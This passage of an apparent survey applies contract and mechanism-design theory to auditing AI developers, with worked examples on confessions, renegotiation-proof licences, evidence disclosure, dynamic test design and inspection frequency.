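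The best value of *k* is about 0.78. Out of 200 developers, 100 are safe and claim to be, 78 are unsafe and make the same claim, and 22 confess. Among those that pass, 75 are safe and 19.5 are unsafe on average, so the evaluator grants 75/94.5 ≈ 0.79. Among those that fail, 25 are safe and 58.5 are unsafe, so it grants 25/83.5 ≈ 0.30. An unsafe claimant therefore expects

0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.30 ≈ 0.42,

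which is what the evaluator must pay for a confession. The table compares this with other values of *k*.

| Unsafe developers that claim to be safe | Licence for a claimant that passes | Licence for a claimant that fails | Licence for confessing | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.195 |
| 78% | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.1846 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.25 | Nobody confesses | 0.1875 |

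Getting every unsafe developer to confess would be worse than having no test. Every developer that claimed to be safe would be safe, so the evaluator would give each of them a full licence, and it would have to offer unsafe developers a full licence too to get them to confess. Even if only half of the unsafe developers confessed, the evaluator would do worse than if it relied on the test alone.

A confession helps the evaluator because it replaces an uncertain reward with a fixed one. An unsafe claimant who doesn't confess gets either 0.79 or 0.30, and the larger error does disproportionate harm because the loss depends on the square of the error. But each confession also makes the remaining claimants look safer, which raises the reward the evaluator must give everyone. Silva proves that the best scheme always has some claimants of the lowest type confess, so offering the choice has some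 value.

In this example, commitment would reduce the loss by 0.0375, from 0.1875 to 0.15. The renegotiation-proof scheme reduces it by only about 0.0029, roughly 8 percent as much.

A more accurate test preserves more of the gain. If safe systems pass 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones 10 percent of the time, the loss is 0.09 with the test alone and about 0.055 with commitment. The best renegotiation-proof scheme, in which about 55 percent of unsafe developers claim to be safe, has a loss of about 0.081, so it keeps about a quarter of the gain from commitment. Silva also shows that the principal does better if the agent dislikes risk, because the principal can then offer less for a confession.

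The possibility of renegotiation changes the original scheme. It raises the licence for a claimant that fails from 0.1 to 0.30 and the licence for confessing from 0.3 to 0.42, but lowers the licence for a claimant that passes from 0.9 to 0.79. A safe developer's average licence falls slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67. An unsafe developer's average licence rises, and is even higher than the 0.375 it would get if the evaluator relied on the test alone.

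With commitment, the evaluator regrets being too strict with safe developers that fail and too lenient with unsafe ones that confess. In the renegotiation-proof scheme, only the excess leniency remains. The evaluator grants claimants exactly what it would like to, given what it knows, but it gives 0.42 to developers it knows are unsafe. Silva applies the same reasoning to investment and predicts that investors who can renegotiate will put too much money into their worst projects and never too little into their best.

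The scheme still needs one firm promise, that the evaluator will not take back the reward for confessing. Silva considers this realistic for defendants in the United States, because the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure protect those who plead guilty. An AI developer that admitted a safety problem would need similar protection.

### When the parties can reopen the terms

Strulovici finds that the types separate completely, whereas Silva finds that some of them pool. Silva attributes the difference to timing. In Strulovici's model, the agent's type always affects which new offers it would accept, so the principal can keep learning by making new offers. In Silva's model, the parties renegotiate after the test result is public, when every type would accept the same offers, so the principal can learn nothing more from their choices.

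Silva's evaluator could still be tempted to reopen the terms before the test result arrives. In the example, about 44 percent of the developers that claim to be safe are unsafe. If the test were still a month away, the evaluator could gain by offering them a second chance to confess on slightly better terms. Developers that expected this would be less willing to confess the first time.

In Silva's solution, the principal waits until just before the result to propose the menu, which leaves no time for a second offer. Just before the results of an AI audit come in, the evaluator would ask the developer to declare how safe its system is. Asking at the start of a long audit would give the evaluator months to renegotiate.

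### From one round to many

The standard doesn't decline over time in Silva's model, because there is only one audit. Instead, the evaluator makes its scheme more lenient at the outset so that it won't want to change the terms later. An outsider comparing the published terms with the final licences would see no change, even though the prospect of renegotiation had shaped both. A stable standard is therefore not evidence that the evaluator could have committed to a stricter one.

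The scheme no longer works if the same system comes back for another audit. Suppose the evaluator runs an independent test on the second visit and sets the new licence alone, using everything it has learned. A developer that confessed on the first visit then gets nothing on the second, while an unsafe developer that claimed to be safe can still expect a licence of about 0.34, because its test results may leave some doubt about whether it is unsafe. To make up for that loss, the evaluator would have to offer about 0.76 for a confession on the first visit instead of 0.42. With the same share of developers confessing, it would do worse over the two visits than if it had relied on the tests alone.

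This is the ratchet effect again, with the auditee hiding a weakness instead of a strength. It doesn't arise if each audit concerns a new system whose safety is unrelated to the last one's. The evaluator could then use the same scheme every time, and nothing in Silva's model would make its standard fall.

Strulovici points out that his model can also describe a long relationship, in which the parties carry out the current contract in every period and may agree to change it for the future. The probability of an interruption then becomes the rate at which they discount later periods. If they are patient, the terms quickly approach the efficient contracts and stay close to them. In the example with fees, reluctant developers would soon have a test with a rigour close to 1, twice what an evaluator with commitment would give them, and repeated renegotiation would not lower it. Those terms are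 efficient only for the two parties, though, and may still expose other people to too much risk.

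## 1989 to 2026: when the best scheme loses nothing to renegotiation

An evaluator that could not commit lost something in every example in the last section, but in other settings it loses little or nothing. This can happen when its reputation is worth more than any single concession, when its auditees hold proof that they can hide but not forge, or when its contract makes every new offer too expensive.

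### Holding out when there is no last round

The evaluator in the earlier Coasian example lowered its demand almost at once because every developer would accept a standard of 4. Once the demand reaches 4, every developer has been approved. Developers can therefore foresee a last round, in which the evaluator doesn't have to consider how its choice affects later demands.

Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, proved that the Coasian result can fail. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the seller can earn, in some equilibrium, any payoff from zero up to what a single binding price would earn. Li explains that this holds when the least interested buyer values the good at zero.

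Suppose the highest standard a developer would accept is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The evaluator again gains whatever standard it obtains, and the discount factor is 0.99. With a binding demand of 0.5, the evaluator would gain 0.25 on average. In the ordinary Coasian equilibrium, the evaluator first demands about 0.09, lowers its demand by 9 percent after each refusal, and gains about 0.045 on average.

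But in another equilibrium, the evaluator opens at 0.5 and lowers its demand by only 0.1 percent a round. Developers that would accept a standard of about 0.55 or more agree at once, because waiting would gain them too little. If the evaluator ever cuts its demand faster, the remaining developers conclude that it has given in and expect the Coasian path from then on.

After the first round, keeping to the slow path is worth about 0.023 to the evaluator for each developer it started with, while giving in is worth at most 0.014. As more developers accept, both amounts shrink by the same proportion, so the evaluator never wants to give in. Its total gain is about 0.248, or 99 percent of what it would get with commitment.

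A legal minimum standard could undermine this equilibrium. If the law forbids approval below 0.2, then after demanding 0.2 the evaluator has nobody left whom it could legally approve, so there is a last round again. By the usual Coasian argument, frequent offers would then push the demand down toward 0.2. The minimum would keep the standard from falling to zero but would also stop the evaluator from holding out near 0.5.

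The result shows only that a strict standard can last. The fast and slow paths are both equilibria with the same developers and evaluator, and the outcome depends on which path everyone expects.

Li describes another way to avoid the Coasian decline that works even with a positive floor. If the seller can offer a full menu in every round and each sale is final, the seller earns its commitment payoff immediately, however patient the two sides are. The best menu in Li's model includes something for every type of buyer, so everyone buys in the first round and nobody is left to receive a better offer.

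In the earlier example with fees, an evaluator in this position would earn the full 0.625, because developers with the weak test could not come back for an upgrade. Li notes that the result no longer applies directly if the parties can renegotiate after a sale, as they might with a renewable subscription. Periodic audits resemble subscriptions more than final sales.

When Li's seller can offer only one package at a time, reputation can again bring it close to its commitment payoff despite the floor. The seller is a data broker. Extra records cost it nothing and buyers can ignore them, so several datasets suit the least interested buyer equally well. This lets the broker credibly choose a later offer that gives other buyers little reason to wait. Li shows that this freedom disappears in a standard model where higher quality costs more to provide. More rigorous tests usually take more work,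 so most evaluators probably lack the broker's freedom.

### Many auditees and one broken promise

Reputation can also protect auditees from the ratchet effect. In *Turning the Ratchet*, a principal deals with a very large number of agents, some with low costs and some with high. If the principal promised a reward to agents that reveal low costs and then refused to pay, every agent would see this, and those that had not yet revealed their costs would never do so. The principal therefore keeps its promises as long as it still has enough to learn.

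This affects the order in which agents come forward. In the best scheme that reveals anything, some low-cost agents reveal themselves in every period, while the others stay in a pool with the high-cost agents. Every low-cost agent eventually comes forward, but there can be no final period of disclosure, because the principal would then have nothing to lose by breaking its promises.

An agent that has just revealed its low costs enters a reward phase. For several periods, it produces more than the efficient amount, and the principal pays it as though its costs were high. Output and pay then fall until the agent produces the efficient amount and earns nothing beyond its costs.

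The principal prefers to pay the reward early, because it is then less tempted to break its remaining promises. It can't pay everything at once, though, since high-cost agents would claim to have low costs, take the money and leave.

Meanwhile, the principal at first asks agents in the pool for less than the efficient amount, then gradually raises its demand toward that amount. An evaluator that followed this pattern would slowly raise its standard for developers that had revealed nothing. It would ask much more of a developer that had just shown its strength, and later relax that demand somewhat. The standard would not fall to the minimum for either group.

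Whether anyone comes forward depends on how much the principal gains from learning an agent's type and how much its promises cost. When both sides are very patient, the principal can sustain disclosure if

gain from knowing an agent's type > discounted length of the reward phase × profit given up per period.

In the paper's numerical example, producing *q* units is worth 2√*q* to the principal and costs a high-cost agent 3 per unit. If a low-cost agent's cost is 2 per unit, the formula gives a gain of about 0.167. With a good choice of output in the reward phase, the principal can reduce the right-hand side to about 0.140, which is less than the gain, so agents reveal their costs. If the lower cost is 2.5, the gain is only about 0.067 and the right-hand side is at least 0.085, so agents don't reveal their costs. As in the model by Freixas and colleagues, types that are nearly alike are the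 hardest to separate.

The analysis also assumes that low-cost agents are not too common. In the example with costs of 2 and 3, they must make up less than two thirds of all agents. Otherwise the principal might prefer to deal only with low-cost agents after breaking a promise.

The number of agents also matters, because disclosure breaks down when the group is fixed and finite and the players are very patient. Once the last agent has come forward, the principal has nothing more to learn and stops giving rewards. The last agent foresees this and stays hidden, so the principal has no reason to keep its promise to the second-to-last agent. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first.

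Disclosure can survive if new agents with unknown costs keep replacing old ones. It can survive even when the condition above fails if replacement is fast enough, because the principal gains little from exploiting an agent that will soon leave.

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI systems, so their evaluators are closer to the finite case. New systems could take the place of new agents if each gave the evaluator something important to learn. Developers would also have to find out when an evaluator broke its word, which is less likely if the terms of each audit are confidential.

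### Proof that auditees can hide but not forge

An evaluator doesn't need a reputation if it never wants to depart from its best scheme. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) study an agent that holds verifiable evidence and decides which pieces to show. They find that, under certain conditions, the outcome is the same whether the principal commits to rewards in advance or sets the reward after seeing the evidence.

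Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein reached a related result in 2006 for a listener who must accept or reject a speaker's request. In 2019, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman showed that commitment is also unnecessary in a class of problems with several agents.

Suppose 100 developers have tried to test their own systems. Forty have a good report, 20 have a bad one, and 40 have no usable report because the test did not run properly. The chance that a system is safe is 0.9 with a good report, 0.3 with a bad one and 0.6 with none. As in Silva's example, the evaluator wants the breadth of each licence to equal the chance that the system is safe. Nobody can forge a report, but a developer with a bad one can claim to have none.

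An evaluator without commitment grants 0.9 to developers that show a good report. Those with bad reports hide them, so 60 developers show nothing. The average chance that their systems are safe is

(40 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3) / 60 = 0.5,

and the evaluator grants each of them 0.5.

An evaluator that can make binding promises would like to grant 0.6 to developers without a report and 0.3 to those with a bad one. No promise can achieve this, because developers with bad reports would still hide them to get the larger licence. The evaluator has to treat both groups alike, and the best single licence for both is again 0.5. It would not want to change this licence later, so it does no better by binding itself in advance.

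Commitment can still affect what the evaluator learns. If the evaluator promises a licence of 0.5 to any developer that shows a bad report, those developers lose nothing by showing it. Without the promise, the evaluator would cut their licences to 0.3 as soon as it saw the reports, so the developers hide them. The licences are the same in both cases, but commitment is still useful to an evaluator that wants to know about the 20 bad results so that someone can fix the problems.

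The equivalence needs several conditions. Hart and colleagues specify that every agent must want the largest possible reward, whatever its type, while the principal wants the reward to fit the type. Agents must be able to withhold evidence but not invent it. The result also assumes, roughly, that an agent reveals everything when it has nothing to gain by hiding anything.

A noisy test can satisfy these conditions. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) defines a piece of evidence by the set of situations in which an agent could produce it. By this definition, if unsafe systems sometimes pass a test, a pass proves that the system passed but not that it is safe. The reports in the example are noisy in this sense, and the equivalence still holds because each developer knows its result before deciding what to show.

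The equivalence no longer holds when the auditee must make its claim before the result arrives. In Silva's example, commitment helped the evaluator because safe developers were more willing than unsafe ones to gamble on the test result.

If the developers already knew their results, all those that had passed would claim to be safe, and all those that had failed would confess. The evaluator would learn no more from the claims than from the results, so commitment would not reduce its loss. This would happen only because the evaluator could no longer use the gamble to separate the types. A scheme can therefore be poor even if the evaluator loses nothing to renegotiation.

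Evidence can be more useful if a second party also knows the truth. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a government that doesn't know how much a building project would harm the environment. A development firm and an environmental organisation both know that the threat is moderate. The firm wants to claim that the threat is low, and only the firm has proof that it isn't low. The organisation wants to claim that the threat is high, and nobody can disprove that.

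Banerjee and colleagues show that the government can still use suitable penalties to get the right decision, as long as any two situations that call for different decisions also differ in at least one party's evidence. They also derive a condition on the evidence under which two informed parties can write a renegotiation-proof contract. In an AI audit, the second party might be a business partner that knows as much about the system as the developer.

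### A coin toss that makes new offers expensive

In 1990, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied a different problem, in which the agent's effort is hidden. Suppose an evaluator pays a developer to do safety work that the evaluator can't observe. A later trial goes well 80 percent of the time if the developer does the work and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. Doing the work lowers the developer's utility by 1, and turning down the contract gives it a utility of 0.

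Let *u* be the utility of the payment after a good trial and *v* the utility of the payment after a bad one. The cheapest contract that gets the work done makes the developer just willing to do the work and just willing to sign:

(0.8 − 0.4)(*u* − *v*) = 1 and 0.8*u* + 0.2*v* − 1 = 0.

This gives *u* = 1.5 and *v* = −1. The developer bears risk because its payment has to depend on the result.

Once the work is done, that risk serves no purpose. Suppose that a payment of *w* is worth ln(1 + *w*) to the developer. The evaluator then pays about 3.48 after a good trial and collects 0.63 after a bad one, so it pays 2.66 on average. A fixed payment of 1.72 would be worth just as much to the developer and save the evaluator 0.94. With a slightly larger fixed payment, both sides would gain. But a developer that expects the same payment whether or not it works has no reason to do the work.

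Fudenberg and Tirole found that with ordinary contracts, the agent makes the effort only some of the time. The principal is less willing to offer full insurance because it doesn't know whether the agent made the effort.

*Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) shows that a different kind of contract can secure full effort at no extra cost. If the evaluator makes a new offer, the developer can report it privately under the original contract before answering. The report triggers a fair coin toss whose result only the developer sees. The utility of both original payments rises by 1, to 2.5 and 0, if the developer wins, and falls by 1, to 0.5 and −2, if the developer loses.

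After the toss, the developer accepts or rejects the new offer. If it accepts, the original contract lapses and its report stays private. If it rejects, the original contract makes the report and the toss public and pays out accordingly.

Net of the cost of the work, the original contract is worth 0 to the developer before the toss, 1 after a win and −1 after a loss. The developer therefore accepts an offer worth between −1 and 1 only if it has lost the toss. The table shows how this affects the evaluator if the developer has done the work.

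| New offer | Developer's response | Evaluator's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the original contract | 2.66 |
| Fixed payment worth just over −1 | Accepts only after losing the toss | 4.47 |
| Fixed payment worth just over 0 | Accepts only after losing the toss | 5.33 |
| Fixed payment worth just over 1 | Always accepts | 6.39 |

Every offer the developer might accept costs the evaluator more than leaving the contract unchanged, so the evaluator makes no offer and the coin toss never happens. The developer knows its payment will depend on the trial, so it does the work.

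In this version, the developer is also indifferent between working and not working, and would lose nothing on average by reporting an offer that was never made. Attar and colleagues adjust the payments slightly so that the agent strictly prefers to work and to report only real offers. They can then prove that full effort is the only equilibrium outcome when the principal chooses the contract.

The developer's report has to stay private while the evaluator decides what to offer. An evaluator that could see the report could make an offer that attracted only a developer that hadn't reported anything. But a court must be able to see the report later to check that the payments are correct. Pollrich's mediated audits used a third party to keep such information private. Attar and colleagues instead have the contract disclose the information when it pays out.

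They suggest that a smart contract, a program running on a blockchain, could do this. The agent would first record a scrambled version of its report and later publish the original, so that anyone could check the two against each other. They include a working example but warn that it is not secure enough for real use.

The design is also compatible with a legal limit on commitment, which is that courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation. In a 1919 New York case, Justice Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." The design leaves the parties free to change their contract, but the agent needs time to report an offer before answering it.

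An earlier version, *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), based the right to report on the legal doctrine of duress, which protects a party's ability to seek advice before signing. The 2026 version argues that the principal cannot remove this right by demanding an immediate answer, because any change to the original contract needs the agent's consent.

The evaluator could try to avoid the coin toss by offering a side contract that leaves the original in place. It could promise to make up the difference between the original payments and a fixed sum, but only if the original contract pays its normal amounts. The developer would then do best to report nothing and sign the side contract, which gives it full insurance. Attar and colleagues say a modified design can prevent this too, by paying a fixed amount after a bad outcome so that the payment no longer reveals what the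 developer reported.

If the evaluator can cancel the contract alone, however, the developer has nothing to fall back on when it rejects an offer. The coin toss therefore does not solve the ratchet effect, because it can stop the evaluator from softening its terms with the developer's consent but not from imposing new terms alone.

### When the auditee hides its type

In most of the audits described so far, the auditee hides its type rather than its effort. Attar and colleagues see no specific reason why their approach would fail in such audits, but they leave a full analysis to later work. Silva's example suggests that the coin toss would not carry over easily.

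When a safe developer fails the test under the commitment scheme in that example, both sides want to raise its licence from 0.1 to 1. A coin toss could raise or lower the licence, but it could not raise it above 1. The evaluator wants to grant 1 anyway, so a win for the developer would not punish the evaluator for reopening the terms.

The toss could decide a payment instead. Suppose the evaluator owes the developer 10 if the developer wins, and the developer owes the evaluator 10 if it loses. Suppose also that neither side minds risk, and that widening the licence from 0.1 to 1 is worth 0.9 to the developer. The evaluator could offer to cancel the toss payment and grant the full licence for a fee of just under 10.9. A developer that has lost the toss would accept, because it would otherwise owe 10 and keep the narrow licence. One that has won would refuse and collect its 10.

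The two payments of 10 cancel out on average, and half the time the evaluator also grants the wider licence and collects almost 0.9 for it. The evaluator therefore still gains by making the offer. Raising the payments from 10 to 1,000 would make no difference, because they would still cancel out.

The toss works in the hidden-effort example because the developer dislikes risk. Raising the developer's utility by 1 adds about 6.3 to the evaluator's average payment, while lowering it by 1 saves only about 2.3, so the evaluator loses from the toss on average. A large company may care much less about a gamble of this size than an individual would.

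The design may therefore be better suited to paying auditors than to licensing developers. An individual inspector's effort is hard to observe, and an inspector whose pay depends on later back-checks bears real risk. After the inspection, the inspector and the employer might both prefer to replace that pay with a fixed fee. If inspectors foresee this, the back-checks no longer give them a reason to inspect carefully, which is the problem Fudenberg and Tirole described.

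## 2019 to 2026: evaluators who choose a new test as they learn

In most of the models so far, the evaluator adjusts a price, a licence or an audit rate, while the test stays the same. Since 2019, economists have also studied evaluators that redesign the test as their beliefs change. In these models, the test often becomes less demanding as an auditee's record improves. This can be because the evaluator has less to learn, or because it can no longer keep to a strict plan.

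### Who pays for the next trial, and when it takes place

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study an informer, such as a drug company, that pays for research to persuade an evaluator to approve something. They compare approval processes in which the two sides have different powers of commitment.

An example shows why commitment matters here. Each trial is the test from the opening example, which 54 of 60 safe systems and 12 of 40 unsafe ones pass, but now neither side knows whether a system is safe. The evaluator gains 1 by approving a safe system and loses 2 by approving an unsafe one, so it approves only if it thinks the probability that the system is safe is above two thirds. The developer loses 1 for each trial and gains 2 from approval.

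One pass raises the belief to 82 percent, which is enough for approval. But a fail in a second trial would lower it to 39 percent and reverse the decision, so the evaluator will ask for that trial, since the developer pays for it. If one pass were enough, the developer would gain 0.66 × 2 − 1 = 0.32 on average. Because it needs two, it would lose about 0.62 on average, so it never starts testing. An evaluator that could commit to approving after one pass would gain 0.54 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.30 per developer instead of nothing. Here the evaluator would use commitment to keep its standard low. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does best by giving the authority to the informer.

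The timing of checks matters as well as their number. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality depends on its effort and whose reputation depends on inspections. The regulator should inspect at fixed intervals if it mainly wants information, and at random with a constant probability if it mainly wants to motivate the firm. Under a fixed schedule, the firm has little reason to make an effort just after an inspection, because the next one is far away. Random checks keep its incentive equally strong every day. In the 2018 version of the paper, the regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of the rest, and draws its random inspections from the second.

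Fixed inspection schedules can also motivate compliance if auditees report their own failures. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that the principal can then maximize compliance by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while the agent has reported itself non-compliant.

### A test that unsafe developers can imitate their way through

In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) let the evaluator choose a new test at every moment. The evaluator can approve the developer, reject it, or keep it on probation, which costs the evaluator *k* a year. During probation, the evaluator chooses how hard to look for two kinds of evidence. A pass proves that the developer is behaving like a safe one and leads to approval, while a fail proves that it isn't and leads to rejection.

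A safe developer always behaves well, and an unsafe one can imitate it at a cost of *c* a year. If it does, the two produce the same evidence, so the evaluator learns nothing. The evaluator therefore has to keep its test weak enough that imitation isn't worthwhile.

To see how weak, let *H* be the developer's payoff from approval, *F* its payoff from rejection, and *V* what an unsafe developer expects if it stays on probation. Passes arrive at a rate of λ_G a year for a developer that behaves well, and fails arrive at a rate of λ_B a year for one that doesn't. Over a short period *dt*, an unsafe developer that imitates

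- pays *c dt*,
- gains a chance λ_G *dt* of passing, which is worth *H* − *V*, and
- avoids a chance λ_B *dt* of failing, which would cost it *V* − *F*.

It therefore has no reason to imitate as long as

λ_G(*H* − *V*) + λ_B(*V* − *F*) ≤ *c*.

This works like a budget that the evaluator can use to look for passes or for fails. Let *H* = 10, *F* = −2 and *c* = 3. If *V* = 0, the developer loses 2 from a fail and gains 10 from a pass, so the fail rate can reach 3/2 = 1.5 a year or the pass rate can reach 3/10 = 0.3 a year. If *V* = 4, the developer loses 6 from a fail and gains 6 from a pass, so either rate can reach 3/6 = 0.5 a year.

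Looking for fails therefore has little downside when an unsafe developer expects little, because the developer has little to lose, while looking for passes has little downside when the developer expects a lot. The value of 4 only illustrates the formula. In the equilibrium that Cetemen and Dilmé find, no unsafe developer on probation ever gets approval, so *V* stays between −2 and 0.

### Why the test weakens and the decisions are still correct

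To follow the test over time, suppose that 25 of 100 developers are safe and that both sides discount the future at 25 percent a year. Suppose also that the evaluator loses 0.25 for each year of probation, gains 10 by approving a safe system, and loses 40 by approving an unsafe one. The table gives the solution of Cetemen and Dilmé's equations for a developer that has produced no result yet.

| Time on probation | Unsafe developers left | Belief that the system is safe | Fail rate per year | Pass rate per year |
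|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75 | 25% | 7.9 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 38 | 40% | 4.3 | 0 |
| Just before 12 weeks | 25 | 50% | 3.0 | 0 |
| From 12 weeks | 25, then falling | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the first 12 weeks, the evaluator looks only for fails, and it searches less intensively as the clean weeks accumulate. It uses its whole budget, so an unsafe developer's expected loss from failing is always 3 a year. *V* already includes this risk, so a surviving developer's prospects must improve enough to offset it. With a discount rate of *r*, *V* therefore rises by *c* + *rV* a year, which is at least 2.5 here.

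In the example, *V* rises from about −1.62 to −1. The developer loses only 0.38 from a fail at the start but 1 after 12 weeks. To keep unsafe developers from imitating, the evaluator has to reduce the fail rate from 3/0.38 ≈ 7.9 to 3/1 = 3.

Once the belief reaches 50 percent, looking for passes is as useful as looking for fails, and the evaluator does both at the same rate. Of the 50 developers left, safe ones pass as fast as unsafe ones fail, so going without a result no longer changes the belief. The evaluator keeps this test until a result arrives, which takes another four years on average. It eventually approves all 25 safe developers and rejects all 75 unsafe ones.

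A search for fails never ends in approval, however many clean months pass. Just before an approval, an unsafe developer would expect a payoff of almost 10. It would lose nearly 12 by failing, so the fail rate could be no higher than about 0.25. It would gain almost nothing by passing, so the pass rate could be very high. The evaluator would therefore do better to look for passes. By the same logic, a search for passes never ends in rejection.

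With a higher prior, the evaluator starts by looking for passes. If 60 of 100 developers are safe, it approves 20 of the safe ones in about 18 months, which lowers its belief that any remaining developer is safe to 50 percent. Unsafe developers then wait longer on average than safe ones, while the reverse is true when the evaluator starts by looking for fails.

An evaluator with commitment would keep the test constant. Suppose that the fail rate can't exceed 12 a year and that the evaluator is initially 25 percent sure that the system is safe. With commitment, it would set a fail rate of 12 and a pass rate of about 0.21 a year. After six months without a result, it would be 99 percent sure that the system was safe, but it would still wait for a pass, which takes nearly five years on average. Without commitment, it would approve the system instead of waiting. Unsafe developers would foresee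 this and imitate safe ones until the evaluator approved.

The evaluator's payoff is about 0.99 per developer with commitment and 0.91 without. The evaluator gains because commitment lets it reject unsafe developers after about a month on average, instead of about a year and a half, though safe developers wait longer. In this model, the evaluator loses time when the test weakens, but its decisions are no less accurate.

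That holds only for developers that enter probation. In the example, the evaluator approves a developer at once if its belief that the developer is safe is above about 88 percent. If 90 of 100 developers were safe, it would therefore approve the 10 unsafe ones too. If imitation cost less than about 0.38 a year, the evaluator would test nobody and decide on the prior alone, because the only tests that unsafe developers wouldn't imitate would be too weak to justify probation.

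Cetemen and Dilmé also assume that the evaluator must approve after a pass and reject after a fail, which is a limited form of commitment. They solve for equilibria within a restricted class, and their tests never give a wrong result. They show that the evaluator would gain nothing by deliberately adding errors, but they do not cover tests with unavoidable errors.

### Fewer checks for a good record

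The evaluator in that model never stops testing a developer on probation, because it has no other source of information. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models an evaluator that decides in each round whether to check the auditee or trust it. Some auditees are always honest, and the others deceive when it benefits them. A check reveals what the auditee did in that round, and in the basic version of the model, a detected deception ends the relationship.

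Suppose that 60 percent of auditees are always honest and that the others deceive half the time. One clean check raises the belief that an auditee is honest to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75 percent,

and two more raise it to 86 and then 92 percent. As the belief rises, a check is less likely to find anything, so the evaluator checks less. Lukyanov predicts that inspections will be most frequent early in a relationship, especially if deception is profitable and checks are cheap, and that relationships will tend to end soon after a burst of inspections.

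The evaluator has a reputation too. Auditees think it may be the kind that always checks, and they can see whether it does, so the first time it skips a check, they know it isn't. Tapering therefore reduces the deterrence that earlier checks created. These conclusions depend on several regularity conditions that Lukyanov assumes rather than derives from the basic set-up.

Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, find that a funder that cannot commit in advance audits agencies with intermediate reputations. Cheaper audits benefit the funder, but they reduce the work it can expect in the long run from agencies it would audit either way. This happens because the funder demands a higher reputation before it will continue funding, and fewer of the agencies that might divert money reach it. Anyone who judged monitoring by the number of completed projects would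 therefore mistake an improvement for a failure.

### When missed audits reveal a weak inspector

Deterrence can also decline when the evaluator is trying as hard as it can. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to carry out audits. A functioning inspector chooses how hard to try, but even maximum effort doesn't guarantee an audit. A constrained inspector audits at a fixed rate lower than a functioning one achieves with low effort.

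Suppose that 20 percent of inspectors are constrained and audit 10 percent of the time, while functioning ones at maximum effort audit 60 percent of the time. The firm at first expects an audit with a probability of 50 percent. After one round without an audit, the chance that its inspector is constrained is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36 percent.

After three missed audits, it is 74 percent, and the firm expects an audit with a probability of only 23 percent.

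Suppose also that an audit detects a violation 80 percent of the time, that an undetected violation gains the firm 1, and that a detected one costs it 3, including lost future business. The firm then violates if it thinks the probability of an audit is below about 31 percent. It complies after two missed audits, when it puts that probability at 32 percent, and violates after three. The firm's belief has changed, but both kinds of inspector behave as before, so an inspector already making its maximum effort can't restore deterrence by trying harder.

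If an audit in the fourth round finds nothing, the chance that the inspector is constrained falls to 32 percent, and the expected audit rate recovers to 44 percent. The firm must know that the audit took place, so a public list of violations would not be enough.

Lukyanov also compares inspection systems with the same average capacity but different minimums. Suppose in the example that constrained inspectors audit 30 percent of the time and functioning ones 55 percent. The expected audit rate again starts at 50 percent, but after three missed audits it falls only to 43 percent, rather than 23. A system with a reliable minimum can therefore be more useful than one with a high maximum.

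Lukyanov proves that, under stated conditions on payoffs and beliefs, a long enough run of missed audits leads to this trap in every equilibrium. The proof does not show that such a run is likely, and the required run can be extremely long if the players are very patient.

### A sharper test and a pass mark that slips

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that a more accurate test can be worse for an evaluator that can't commit to a pass mark. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make commitment less important.

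In this model, the agent's score equals the effort it puts into preparing, plus noise. Preparing is easier for better agents. When the test is very noisy, preparation may be wasted, so weak agents don't try. A more precise test rewards preparation more reliably, which encourages more of them to prepare.

Suppose that developers' quality θ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, that effort *e* reduces a developer's payoff by *e*/θ, and that approval adds 1 to the developer's payoff and θ − 1.6 to the evaluator's. The evaluator therefore wants to approve only the best 40% of developers. The table shows the equilibrium in which some developers prepare, calculated with the exponential noise that Si and Zhou give as one example.

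| Precision of the test | Unqualified developers that prepare, per 100 | Evaluator's gain per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 34 | 2.1 |

At a precision of 10, nearly everyone who prepares passes and nearly everyone who doesn't fails. But 34 unqualified developers have prepared, so they are likely to pass.

The evaluator could keep unqualified developers out by setting the pass mark so high that only qualified developers would find it worth preparing. Its gain would then approach 8 as the test became more precise. But if only qualified developers prepared, a developer that narrowly missed the pass mark would almost certainly be qualified, and the evaluator would want to approve it. Developers expect this, so the pass mark falls until the scores just below it come from a mixture of developers that isn't worth approving. Si and Zhou prove that if the evaluator can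 commit to a pass mark, more precision always helps.

Their model has a single round, so the pass mark is too low from the test's first use rather than falling from year to year. A regulator that improves its test without binding itself to a pass mark may therefore make worse approval decisions, even though each score is more accurate.

### How few checks a committed planner needs

An evaluator that can commit to its rules in advance may need few audits. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, consider a planner that gives one resource to one of several agents in each round and wants it to go to whoever values it most. The planner can't charge for the resource or take it back, and it starts with no information about how much agents usually value the resource. After each round, it can pay to audit the winner and learn how much that agent actually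 valued the resource.

Over *T* rounds, the number of audits their scheme needs grows only with the logarithm of *T*. The total loss from giving the resource to the wrong agent doesn't grow with *T*.

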